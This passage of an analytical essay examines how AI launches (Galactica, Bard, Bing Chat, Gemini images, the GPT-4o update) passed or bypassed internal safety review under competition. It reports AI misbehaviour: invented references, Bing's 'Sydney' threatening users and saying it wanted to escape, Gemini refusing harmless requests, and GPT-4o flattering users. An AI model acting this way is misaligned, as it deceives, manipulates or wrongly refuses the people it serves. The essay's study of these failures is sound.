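The warning also contradicted the advertising. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, summarised Meta's message as an offer of all humanity's knowledge followed by "Be careful though". A disclaimer can work for people who want to study a model's mistakes, or for experts who will check each line. Taylor's "good faith" assumption that people would take the model "warts and all" was reasonable for that audience, but Meta had invited everyone to use it.

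### Was Galactica worse than ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, fifteen days after Galactica. Both models made up facts, and both companies admitted this at launch. Two months later, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but she gave no figures.

So Galactica may well have been no worse than ChatGPT on invented facts, but it was probably worse at handling foolish or ugly requests. Thomas Scialom, one of its makers, said on Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4* that the team had not trained it to follow instructions or used human ratings to improve its answers. A model without that training mostly continues the document it is given, so a title that praised crushed glass produced an article that did the same. OpenAI had given ChatGPT both kinds of training,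 which made it more likely to refuse or to correct the user. In January 2023, LeCun tweeted that training on human ratings "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes", as Digital Trends reported. He was right, but visitors find the most frequent mistakes on the first day.

The two companies also presented their models differently. A wrong answer in a chat looks open to question, while an encyclopedia article with references looks finished. Taylor thinks the chat format was a big part of ChatGPT's success. He doubts that a better model would have saved Galactica, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 election. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Ng (2022) also blamed distrust of Meta for part of the reaction, noting that a little-known company, Stability AI, had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. Greene's article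 supports this view, since it moves quickly from Galactica to Facebook's role in past elections.

But distrust of Meta can't be the whole explanation. In the same year, Meta released OPT-175B, which did worse than Galactica on the stereotype test and which Meta's own researchers said had a "high propensity" for racism. Meta gave it to researchers on request, didn't promise that it could write papers, and never had to withdraw it. This suggests that Galactica's promise to write papers mattered, but we can't tell how much, because ChatGPT differed from Galactica in training, format, advertising and owner all at once.

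A reviewer could have tested LeCun's promise without any new method, by asking Galactica for a paper and looking up the references.

### What Meta changed for Llama

Meta released its next language model, Llama, on 24 February 2023. This time Meta offered no public demo, and researchers had to fill in a form to get the model. LeCun said this was because, after Galactica, "people threw vitriol at our face". Within about a week, someone had posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the model. But Meta had presented Llama as material for researchers, so nobody could accuse it of promising the public reliable science.

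Llama also makes it harder to blame Galactica's failure on the size of its team. LeCun said in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) that 13 people had built the first version of Llama. A small team can release a flawed model without a scandal if it offers less to fewer people.

Pineau said Meta had also learned to publish its models with a guide to responsible use, which Galactica had lacked. The decision to release the next version openly went much higher up. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated it every week until Mark Zuckerberg settled it by saying "Tell me how". After the reaction to the demo, Meta never released the Overleaf assistant, which found and inserted citations inside the editor. Scialom had tried it and thought it worked very well.

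## Bard and Bing Chat, 2023: warnings set aside under competition

Galactica's makers had hurried to get ahead of larger rivals, and after ChatGPT's success the larger companies hurried too. Microsoft presented Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to some users on 21 March. At both companies, staff who worked on risks had objected in writing before the launch. Google had also refused for years to release a product of this kind.

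### Why Google had said no

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began it as a side project around 2018, and Google described it in a 2020 research paper under the name Meena. His team asked to release it, at least in a limited form. According to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Fox Business, Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Some employees also had Tay in mind.

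Noam Shazeer then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and similar models use. He and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers use LaMDA, build it into the voice assistant on Google's phones and speakers, and put up a public demo. Executives repeatedly refused. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked the two to stay but would not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company.

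Google held LaMDA back partly on principle and partly because executives worried that an embarrassing demo would hurt its reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Google already dominated search, so it had little to gain from releasing such a tool, and no competitor was forcing it to.

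### What changed after ChatGPT

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, met the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, attended and later described the meeting to her staff. In a recording obtained by The New York Times and quoted in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, she summed up Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She added that some executives had said they would keep to their safety standards. In an internal presentation from that winter, Google set out a "Green Lane" for quicker approvals and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

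Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) gives the most detailed account of what followed, drawing on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. In December, Gennai told her group that child safety still had to reach 100%, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, meaning the reduction of bias. She was lowering the pass mark because of the schedule, before the group had evaluated Bard, though 99% may never have been a realistic target.

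Employees also told Bloomberg that the leadership had decided to call new products "experiments", thinking the public might then forgive their faults.

Google announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft's event. In a demonstration, Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. Fortune (2023) reported that employees complained the company had rushed the announcement. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from the clothing company Gap's earnings report, but an independent researcher found them only later. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice-president, denied in court that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* quoted her as saying that Microsoft's announcement "also had several errors in it", but errors in both are what one would expect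 if both companies were rushing.

### The warnings about Bard

In February, a Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. With so many readers, each could assume that someone else would act. Shortly before the launch, Google asked its staff to test the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". A third wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a fourth that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

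These are the most striking complaints from a trial meant to collect them, so they don't show how often Bard failed. Some staff told Bloomberg that Google had checked Bard enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. None of the reports describes anyone following Bard's flying or diving advice. But the testers had found the faults by asking ordinary questions, as Galactica's critics had, so Google's executives could not claim that nobody had looked for them.

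In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources likewise said she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputed this, telling Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with a limited experimental launch, with disclaimers and stronger guardrails. She told The New York Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions". She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. Google's spokesman said responsible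 AI remained a top priority, and the company said it had made the release a limited experiment because of these debates.

Her point about experiments is the most revealing part of the reply. Google's undated outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, ends with a step in which reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue the AI application". The outline also says that each review is unique, so it can't show that Gennai broke a rule. But if it describes the normal practice in March 2023, calling Bard an experiment lowered the public's expectations and also took away the reviewers' power to say no, leaving them only to list dangers.

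Anyone with both versions of the document could check whether Gennai softened the evaluation or made it harsher. The senior leaders may have seen only her version. If she softened it, they may have approved Bard without knowing how strongly the reviewers objected, whereas if she added risks, they had a fuller warning and launched anyway. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reports a former employee's account that largely matches the reviewers', but that person may be one of the earlier reports' sources, so the account adds little evidence.

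The review was also weaker than its formal steps suggest. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in areas such as biometrics and children. Others said managers had told safety staff not to get in the way of the new AI tools. One former employee who asked to work on fairness said managers discouraged it so consistently that it affected a performance review. Staff can still write a critical evaluation under these conditions, as two of them did, but they have reason to expect that it will hurt them at work without changing the outcome.

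### Bing Chat and the trial in India

Microsoft's ethicists and other employees had raised concerns even earlier, writing around May 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Some argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a program that made things up. Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI, replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing, and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

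Bing's chatbot made headlines a week after the launch, when it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it was in love with him. It also told him he was not happily married, as Fortune (2023) recounted. Other users got threats and insults. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it tended to pick up a user's tone. The company said that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision", and that a product like this could not be developed "solely in the lab". It also reported that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers were a thumbs up, but a failure like the one in Roose's two-hour conversation hardly affects such a figure, however serious it is.

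Microsoft began testing a chat feature with users in India in late 2020, about two years before it launched Bing Chat. During the trials, Bing told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed", according to a post on a Microsoft support forum that Semafor found. Another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The Microsoft representative who replied wasn't sure what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, tweeted that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then conceded that his team had missed some cases.

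These users did speak up, but on a forum that no one with power over the launch was reading. Semafor's reporter was willing to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but not for being surprised, after Microsoft's own experience with Tay, that a chatbot misbehaved. Competition doesn't explain the missed posts very well, because most of the Indian trial was before ChatGPT existed.

A second dispute concerns who approved that trial. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models Microsoft was using, created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft has described this as a "comprehensive pre-release review process" and says the companies used it for GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different account in a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. He said he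 had been told that Microsoft tested a model in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it was an early GPT-4. When the board heard that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said, it did nothing to stop the wider rollout.

The claim was second-hand at that point, and Microsoft flatly denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved GPT-4's first release in early 2023.

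New evidence came in April 2026, when The New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI. In a passage that TheZvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took one of OpenAI's directors aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If that is right, the 2024 denial was false on its central point. The confirmation rests on a single regional outlet, but Hilton's account makes Kokotajlo's version much more likely than it seemed in 2024.

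Even then, the February launch may have had the approval Shaw described. The Indian trial would have skipped the review, and its results would have been available to the people who later reviewed the launch. Nobody has said publicly whether those reviewers saw them.

TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* relayed that OpenAI also urged Microsoft to slow down and warned that reducing inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time. That warning predicted Sydney much better than the ethicists' worries about Facebook groups did. But OpenAI was not a neutral adviser, since it had its own chatbot to promote, and some people at Microsoft had feared that ChatGPT would upstage the new Bing.

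The best-known expression of the mood at Microsoft is a March email from Sam Schillace, a technology executive, who called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He wrote that the first company to bring out a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". He sent the email after the February launch, so it can't be the reason for that decision. Also in March, Microsoft laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team, some of whom had been attending the Bing team's daily meetings. Crampton said that hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

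### How the same evaluation can lead to a launch

Executives can fully believe a risk evaluation and still launch. Suppose reviewers put the chance of a serious public failure at 30% if the company launches now, and at 10% if it spends three more months on fixes. A failure would cost the company $1 billion, so waiting reduces the expected loss by 0.2 × $1 billion, or $200 million. If the company has no rival, the delay costs only $50 million in lost business, so it waits.

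Now a rival launches. The executives think there is a 4% chance that waiting will lose them $10 billion of business for good, which makes the expected cost of delay $400 million. They launch, although the reviewers' figures are exactly the same as before. (All of these numbers are invented.)

In general, a company that reasons this way launches now if

D > (p − q) × F,

where D is the cost of delay, p and q are the chances of failure now and later, and F is what a failure costs the company. Before the rival appeared, a delay that cut the risk by more than 5 percentage points was worth having. Afterwards it had to cut the risk by more than 40 points, which is impossible when the whole risk is 30%. More tests that confirmed the 30% would be useless to the reviewers. They could stop the launch only by showing that a failure was much more likely, or much more expensive, than anyone had thought.

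The "experiment" label affects F. If the public forgives half of the damage because of the label, waiting is worth only $100 million, and the case for launching gets stronger even though the product hasn't improved.

The calculation so far includes only the company's own costs. If a failure also does $2 billion of harm to other people, waiting is worth 0.2 × $3 billion, or $600 million, and the launch is a mistake for society as a whole, though still a good bet for the company. The label does not protect a diver who gets hurt by trusting a bad answer. Part of the $400 million is not a loss to the public, because a rival gains the business that the company loses. But delay also deprives people of a useful product for three months, and a reviewer who ignores this will be too cautious.

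It is hard to say how well the example fits Google. Google refused to release LaMDA but released Bard, which was partly built on LaMDA's technology, under the same principles. Competition wasn't the only thing that changed in between, since Google said it had improved the model's safety and accuracy, and it limited Bard's release. The $100 billion fall in Alphabet's value is ambiguous too. It could mean that investors punish a single wrong answer severely, which would be a reason to wait, or that they feared Google had fallen behind Microsoft, which would be a reason to hurry.

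### When both sides reason this way

The example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this kind of race, though for AI much more powerful than Bard. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, for enmity, is how much the team minds losing.

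In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower can win by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a chance of almost s − Δ of a safe victory, worth 1 to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because a safe victory by the leader is worth 1 − e to it. The follower therefore does better by cutting safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't be more careful than that without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

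With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is halved, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If no team has a lead, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

This matches Google's history fairly well. Google could keep LaMDA internal while it seemed comfortably ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. ChatGPT's release suddenly gave every competitor that kind of knowledge.

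However, the model assumes a single race with one prize, and it's doubtful that competition over chatbots was like that. Schillace thought it was, but Pichai told Google's staff the opposite in February 2023, writing that some of the company's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. If he believed this, he had less reason to hurry than the model implies. The model also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, while Bing's outbursts embarrassed mainly Microsoft, which should have made Microsoft more careful.

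For these two launches, the model's least realistic assumption is that safety always slows a team down. Some precautions do cause long delays, such as another three months of training, but reading the support forum for a product on trial takes an afternoon. The model also leaves out reviewers. It treats each team as a single decision-maker who knows exactly how safe the product is, so nobody in it can edit an evaluation or forget to pass on a complaint.

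### Shorter testing at OpenAI

OpenAI, whose warning Microsoft reportedly ignored, later faced similar accusations from its own staff. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to finish the catastrophic-risk tests on a new model, GPT-4o, in about a week to meet the leadership's May launch date. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

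In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, instead of the months they once had. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

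The company has a point, because a program can do in an hour what once took people a week, and a model that differs little from the last one needs less checking. But people found the dangers that the GPT-4 tester described only after months with the model, and automation doesn't obviously shorten that kind of search.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very powerful AI, said when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Kokotajlo said that the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Commercial pressure was also built into OpenAI's structure, since a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity controlled a business that needed to sell products. Fortune (2025) described this conflict as still unresolved.

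The New Yorker's 2026 investigation also alleged that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved the features of a forthcoming model. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, director Helen Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved "the most controversial features". Even TheZvi, a blog that is scathing about Altman, said the magazine had framed some details to look suspicious, though it called the article mostly fair. The allegation is serious because directors who believe a review has taken place have no reason to ask for one. But both this allegation and the story of the Indian trial date from 2022, and neither shows how long OpenAI tested the models it released in 2026.

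## Gemini's images of people, 2024: checks with narrow remits

At the beginning of February 2024, a year after announcing its chatbot Bard, Google added a feature that generated pictures from written descriptions. It renamed the chatbot Gemini the same month. On 22 February, three weeks after adding the feature, Google turned off all pictures of people because Gemini was getting the race and sex of historical figures wrong.

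*Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) lists female popes, female Asian knights, and Nazis who were almost all Black among Gemini's images. The business newsletter Stratechery noticed that Gemini also seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men. Conservative politicians and newspapers seized on the pictures as proof of bias. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* was unsympathetic to that campaign but still called it "an obvious factual error" to draw German soldiers of the 1930s without a single white man.

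### How the tuning could produce these pictures

The day after the pause, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players, for instance, probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He wrote that the model had also become much more cautious "over time" than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests. If the model did change over time, reviewers may have approved an earlier version that still answered those requests.

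There were good reasons for some tuning. Image generators learn from pictures on the web and repeat the stereotypes in them. Platformer quoted a New York magazine article on Midjourney, an early generator that tended to produce a pouting white woman when given the word "woman". A chatbot also rarely has information about who is using it, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits the user. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the tuning a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024).

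Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked. According to Platformer, Gemini rewrote users' requests before drawing anything, as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had done when it added gender and racial diversity to prompts. Solana gave a more detailed account in *Google's Culture of Fear*, based on unnamed people close to the project. In his account, Gemini passed a request for a picture to a smaller language model used only to rewrite requests. "Show me an auto mechanic" became a list that included an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The smaller model learned to do this from examples that another model had written by following pages of instructions on diversity. The image model then checked the new wording against the safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those too.

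Solana despises Google's diversity programmes, and the company has not confirmed his description. But if it is right, it explains much of what went wrong, because the checks after the rewriting look for things like self-harm, children and real people, and no step compares the finished picture with the user's original request.

Suppose the rewriting gives each person one of five ethnic groups at random. Four pictures of a footballer will then show more than one group over 99% of the time, which is what Google wanted. But four pictures of a medieval English king will all show a white man only once in 625 tries (0.2^4). The real system was surely less crude, but one request is usually enough to reveal a fault of this kind, whereas a crowd of trolls took hours to find the command that ruined Tay. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted by Stratechery, made the same complaint, writing that requests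 for groups such as Vikings were "the base case, not an edge case".

### What Google tested

On launch day, Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* described the precautions for the underlying image model. Google had added guardrails against "violent, offensive, or sexually explicit content" and filters against pictures of named people, and had done "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming". The post didn't mention historical accuracy. Raghavan listed nearly the same "traps" that Google had guarded against: violence, sexually explicit images and real people.

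Neither post is a test plan, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody tried a historical prompt. But Raghavan was defending the company and would have had reason to mention a test of historical pictures. Google did care about facts elsewhere in the product. In *Bard's latest updates*, the post that announced the image feature, Google also extended a button for checking Bard's written answers against the web to more than 40 languages, but it announced nothing similar for pictures.

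Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in a video that "we definitely messed up" and that it was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*). This can be true even if the testing was "extensive", because a company can test at length for four kinds of harm and never test for a fifth.

Some staff objected before the launch, but to a different problem. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), summarising an investigation by WIRED, says employees tested an "uncensored" version of the image generator. A former employee said the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. The testers asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to stop users from generating images of people at all.

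Google launched with people included, then stopped generating images of them three weeks later, as these testers had asked. But the testers' reason was almost the opposite of what caused the scandal. If "uncensored" means that they were using the model without its tuning, they could see the stereotypes Google wanted to correct but not how the correction changed a picture of a pope. Android Authority thought Google had overcorrected in response to their feedback. That is plausible, but nobody has published the dates that would show whether the tuning came before or after the complaint.

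Dave Willner, who had run trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, which Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available". He was guessing from outside Google, though he had experience of the same job.

### Three checklists and one picture

Such a launch could pass review even if every reviewer did the job properly. Suppose a drawing tool has three reviewers, each with a checklist. The first looks for violence and nudity, the second for real people, and the third for fair representation, which the company defines as showing a range of people in every set of four pictures. None of the checklists includes a question about history.

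Suppose someone asks for "English judges in 1800" and the tool draws four judges in wigs: a Black woman, an Indian man, a Chinese woman and a white man. All English judges at the time were white men. The table shows how the reviewers would mark this set and an accurate one.

| Checklist | Varied judges | Accurate judges |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and nudity | Pass | Pass |
| Real people | Pass | Pass |
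| Fair representation | Pass | Fail |

The first two reviewers have no reason to object to either set. The third scores the inaccurate pictures above the accurate ones, so the checklist favors the fault it should catch. If engineers adjust the tool until it scores well, they will make its historical pictures less accurate, while the executive who reads the summary will see steady improvement.

More care within each remit wouldn't help, because no reviewer is assigned to check for this fault. The third reviewer may well know what English judges looked like in 1800, but has only to check whether the pictures show a range, and they do. To catch the fault, the company has to ask somebody to check something broader, such as whether the user got what they asked for. Raghavan stated that standard after the failure, when he wrote that people who ask for a particular historical context should get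 a picture that "accurately reflects what you ask for".

The real launch was less clear-cut, because Google's list included "offensive" content. A reviewer could have counted an image of a Black Nazi as offensive without stretching the word very far.

Researchers' own tests had similar blind spots. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), which opens with Gemini's images of Nazis, reviewed the standard tests of bias in language models. It found that a model could get a perfect score on many of them by never treating racial groups differently. Such a model could still suggest the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, as Gemini did. Telling a model to correct its own bias sometimes made it worse at recognising real differences.

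A better test has to measure both whether a model recognises cases that call for different treatment and whether it can tell them from cases that call for equal treatment. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) scores these separately. The second score is necessary because a model that always treated groups differently would do well on the first.

It was also feasible to test pictures for historical accuracy. Within five months of Gemini's pause, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced a test that compares the people in generated pictures of historical events with the people who took part. On average, two ways of instructing a model to be diverse cut its accuracy by about 11%. They also nearly tripled the gap in diversity between the people pictured and the actual participants. As a remedy, the researchers looked up who had been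 present and added that to the instructions, which is slower than adding the same sentence to every request.

### What groups do with split information

If nobody at Google had typed a historical prompt, the reviewers had no knowledge of the problem to share. But a group can also choose wrongly when its members together know enough to choose well. In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the group's combined information favours one option, while each member's own share of it favours another.

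Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had 228 students in groups of four choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest of each description was neutral. Of the 18 groups in which every student read the full descriptions, 83% chose A.

In the other groups, the researchers divided the same facts among the four students. Each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, a different two for each student. In one version, they also read all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. A therefore looked weak to each student, although the four could have put together the full description by talking. The researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose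 A.

Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions students already held. In the version that favoured B, 61% preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Students also remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, which most of them had known from the start. Seven of the groups with divided facts chose A, but each had at least two members who already preferred A before the discussion.

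Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of four students has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7^4), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus also thought that people mostly bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

The effect has held up well. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. In the original experiment the ratio was a little under five. Adding people doesn't reliably help, since larger groups tend to talk longer and spend a larger share of the time on what everyone already knows.

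Circulating everyone's notes is not enough either. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people part of the information about some job candidates and then a written discussion that contained all of it. They still hardly ever found the best candidate. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with a murder mystery. When the clues were split among group members, 67% of groups who believed they had enough evidence to solve the case named the right suspect, against 35% of groups who believed they could only make a judgment. Launch reviews usually ask for a judgment, such as whether a risk is acceptable. A group may work harder on a question that has a right answer, such as "Is this what English judges looked like?"

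The Google engineers who built the tuning presumably knew that it applied to nearly every picture of people, and the Search team knew what the public asks for. Solana reported that the safety staff working on image generation did not build on Search's long-established policies, and that offers of help from other teams were "either lost or ignored". That would fit a hidden profile, except that the students sat in one room with one decision to make, and nobody has shown that Google's reviewers ever met to compare what they knew. The missing fact was also unusual, because everyone at Google knew what German soldiers looked like in the 1930s and could only have been unaware of how Gemini drew them.

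### Did staff notice and keep quiet?

Solana and several former employees offer a different explanation, that people at Google knew something was wrong but the company's politics made it risky to object. This is plausible. In 2017 Google fired an engineer, James Damore, over a memo that criticised its diversity policies and called the company an ideological echo chamber. Employees who remembered the firing had reason to hesitate before complaining that a picture was too diverse.

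Solana wrote the fullest account within about a week of the pause, after what he called a flood of employees had contacted him. Almost all of them used the phrase "culture of fear". People who write to a sympathetic journalist during a scandal aren't a fair sample of a company with more than 150,000 employees. These employees also used the phrase to explain why Google invented so little, so their fear wasn't only about race.

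Block and Reingold's article has named witnesses, but the two main ones left Google before the image feature launched. Shaun Maguire left its investment arm in 2019, and David Kiferbaum, a business manager, left in 2023. They described pressure over hiring, and Google's investment arm called Maguire's claims "baseless and factually inaccurate". Their claims, even if all true, are about how Google chose its staff, and neither man could know what the image generator's testers saw.

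Solana's most important claim is evidence against the idea that employees kept quiet out of fear. His sources said that somebody had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If that is true, at least one person was not too frightened to speak, and the team either disagreed or decided to go ahead anyway. The testers in WIRED's investigation also raised race openly, but they were objecting to pictures that demeaned dark-skinned people. An employee could feel safe making that objection and still be afraid to ask why Gemini wasn't showing white Vikings.

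Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, first blamed a different kind of timidity, the whole company's fear of bad press. When users found that Gemini's written answers were politically slanted too, he decided that this explanation was too mild. He now thought that years of dominating search had let people at Google believe they had a duty to tell users what to think. If he was right, nobody needed to be afraid, because the people deciding saw nothing wrong. According to Quartz, Brin said that the left-wing lean was unintended and that competitors' models, including ChatGPT and Grok, would also give strange left-wing answers if tested deeply. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, OpenAI had used the same kind of rewriting, so Google's internal politics aren't needed to explain why the tuning existed, though they could still explain why nobody restrained it.

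Google's own records could settle most of this. If its test logs contain no historical prompts, the cause was a lack of testing. If they contain such prompts and the wrong pictures, Google could compare how often testers reported those pictures with how often they reported a fault that has no politics in it, such as the malformed hands that image generators often draw. Suppose 30 of the 40 testers who saw a bad hand reported it, but only two of the 40 who saw an Asian Viking did. Lack of testing could not explain that difference. Fear could, but so could a belief that the Vikings were intended, because the testers knew Google wanted variety. Private messages might help distinguish these explanations, since a tester who joked about the Vikings to a friend but filed no report had noticed the problem and kept quiet.

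Without those records, a gap in the formal tests is the better-supported explanation. It fits both of Google's lists of precautions and Brin's remark, and it doesn't require assuming hidden motives. Somebody at Google had probably seen a wrong picture, given how easily users got them, but it is still unknown whether that person was afraid, ignored or amused.

### What Google changed

On 27 February, Sundar Pichai told staff that Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". He promised "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini’s ‘unacceptable’ errors and ‘at scale’ fixes*.

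Google had begun some of the restructuring before the scandal. In January, it was breaking up Jen Gennai's review group, two of whose members had recommended blocking Bard. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that Gennai left the group and 90% of its staff moved to the trust and safety division. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form. This reorganisation took place just as Google was preparing to launch the image feature, though no source connects the two.

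In April, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the responsible-AI teams in its research division would move to Google DeepMind, closer to the people who build the models. The company was also standardising its launch requirements and funding more red teaming and broader tests of answers' accuracy. It said the moves would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". This was a sensible response to narrow remits, particularly as Solana's sources could not name anyone responsible for the failure, but it would do much less to help an employee who was afraid to report what a test had found.

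Google (2026) described "cutting-edge, automated adversarial testing", with human experts overseeing its most advanced systems. In July 2026, it launched the image generator in Google Earth and withdrew it a day later.

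## The GPT-4o update, 2025: testers' unease against good measurements

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had tried the new version before launch and told the company that something was off, but the company launched it anyway because users in a trial had liked it. In the Gemini case, nobody has shown that Google's reviewers saw the wrong pictures before launch.

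OpenAI described this decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), probably the fullest account any AI company has given of how it reviewed a release and why it approved it.

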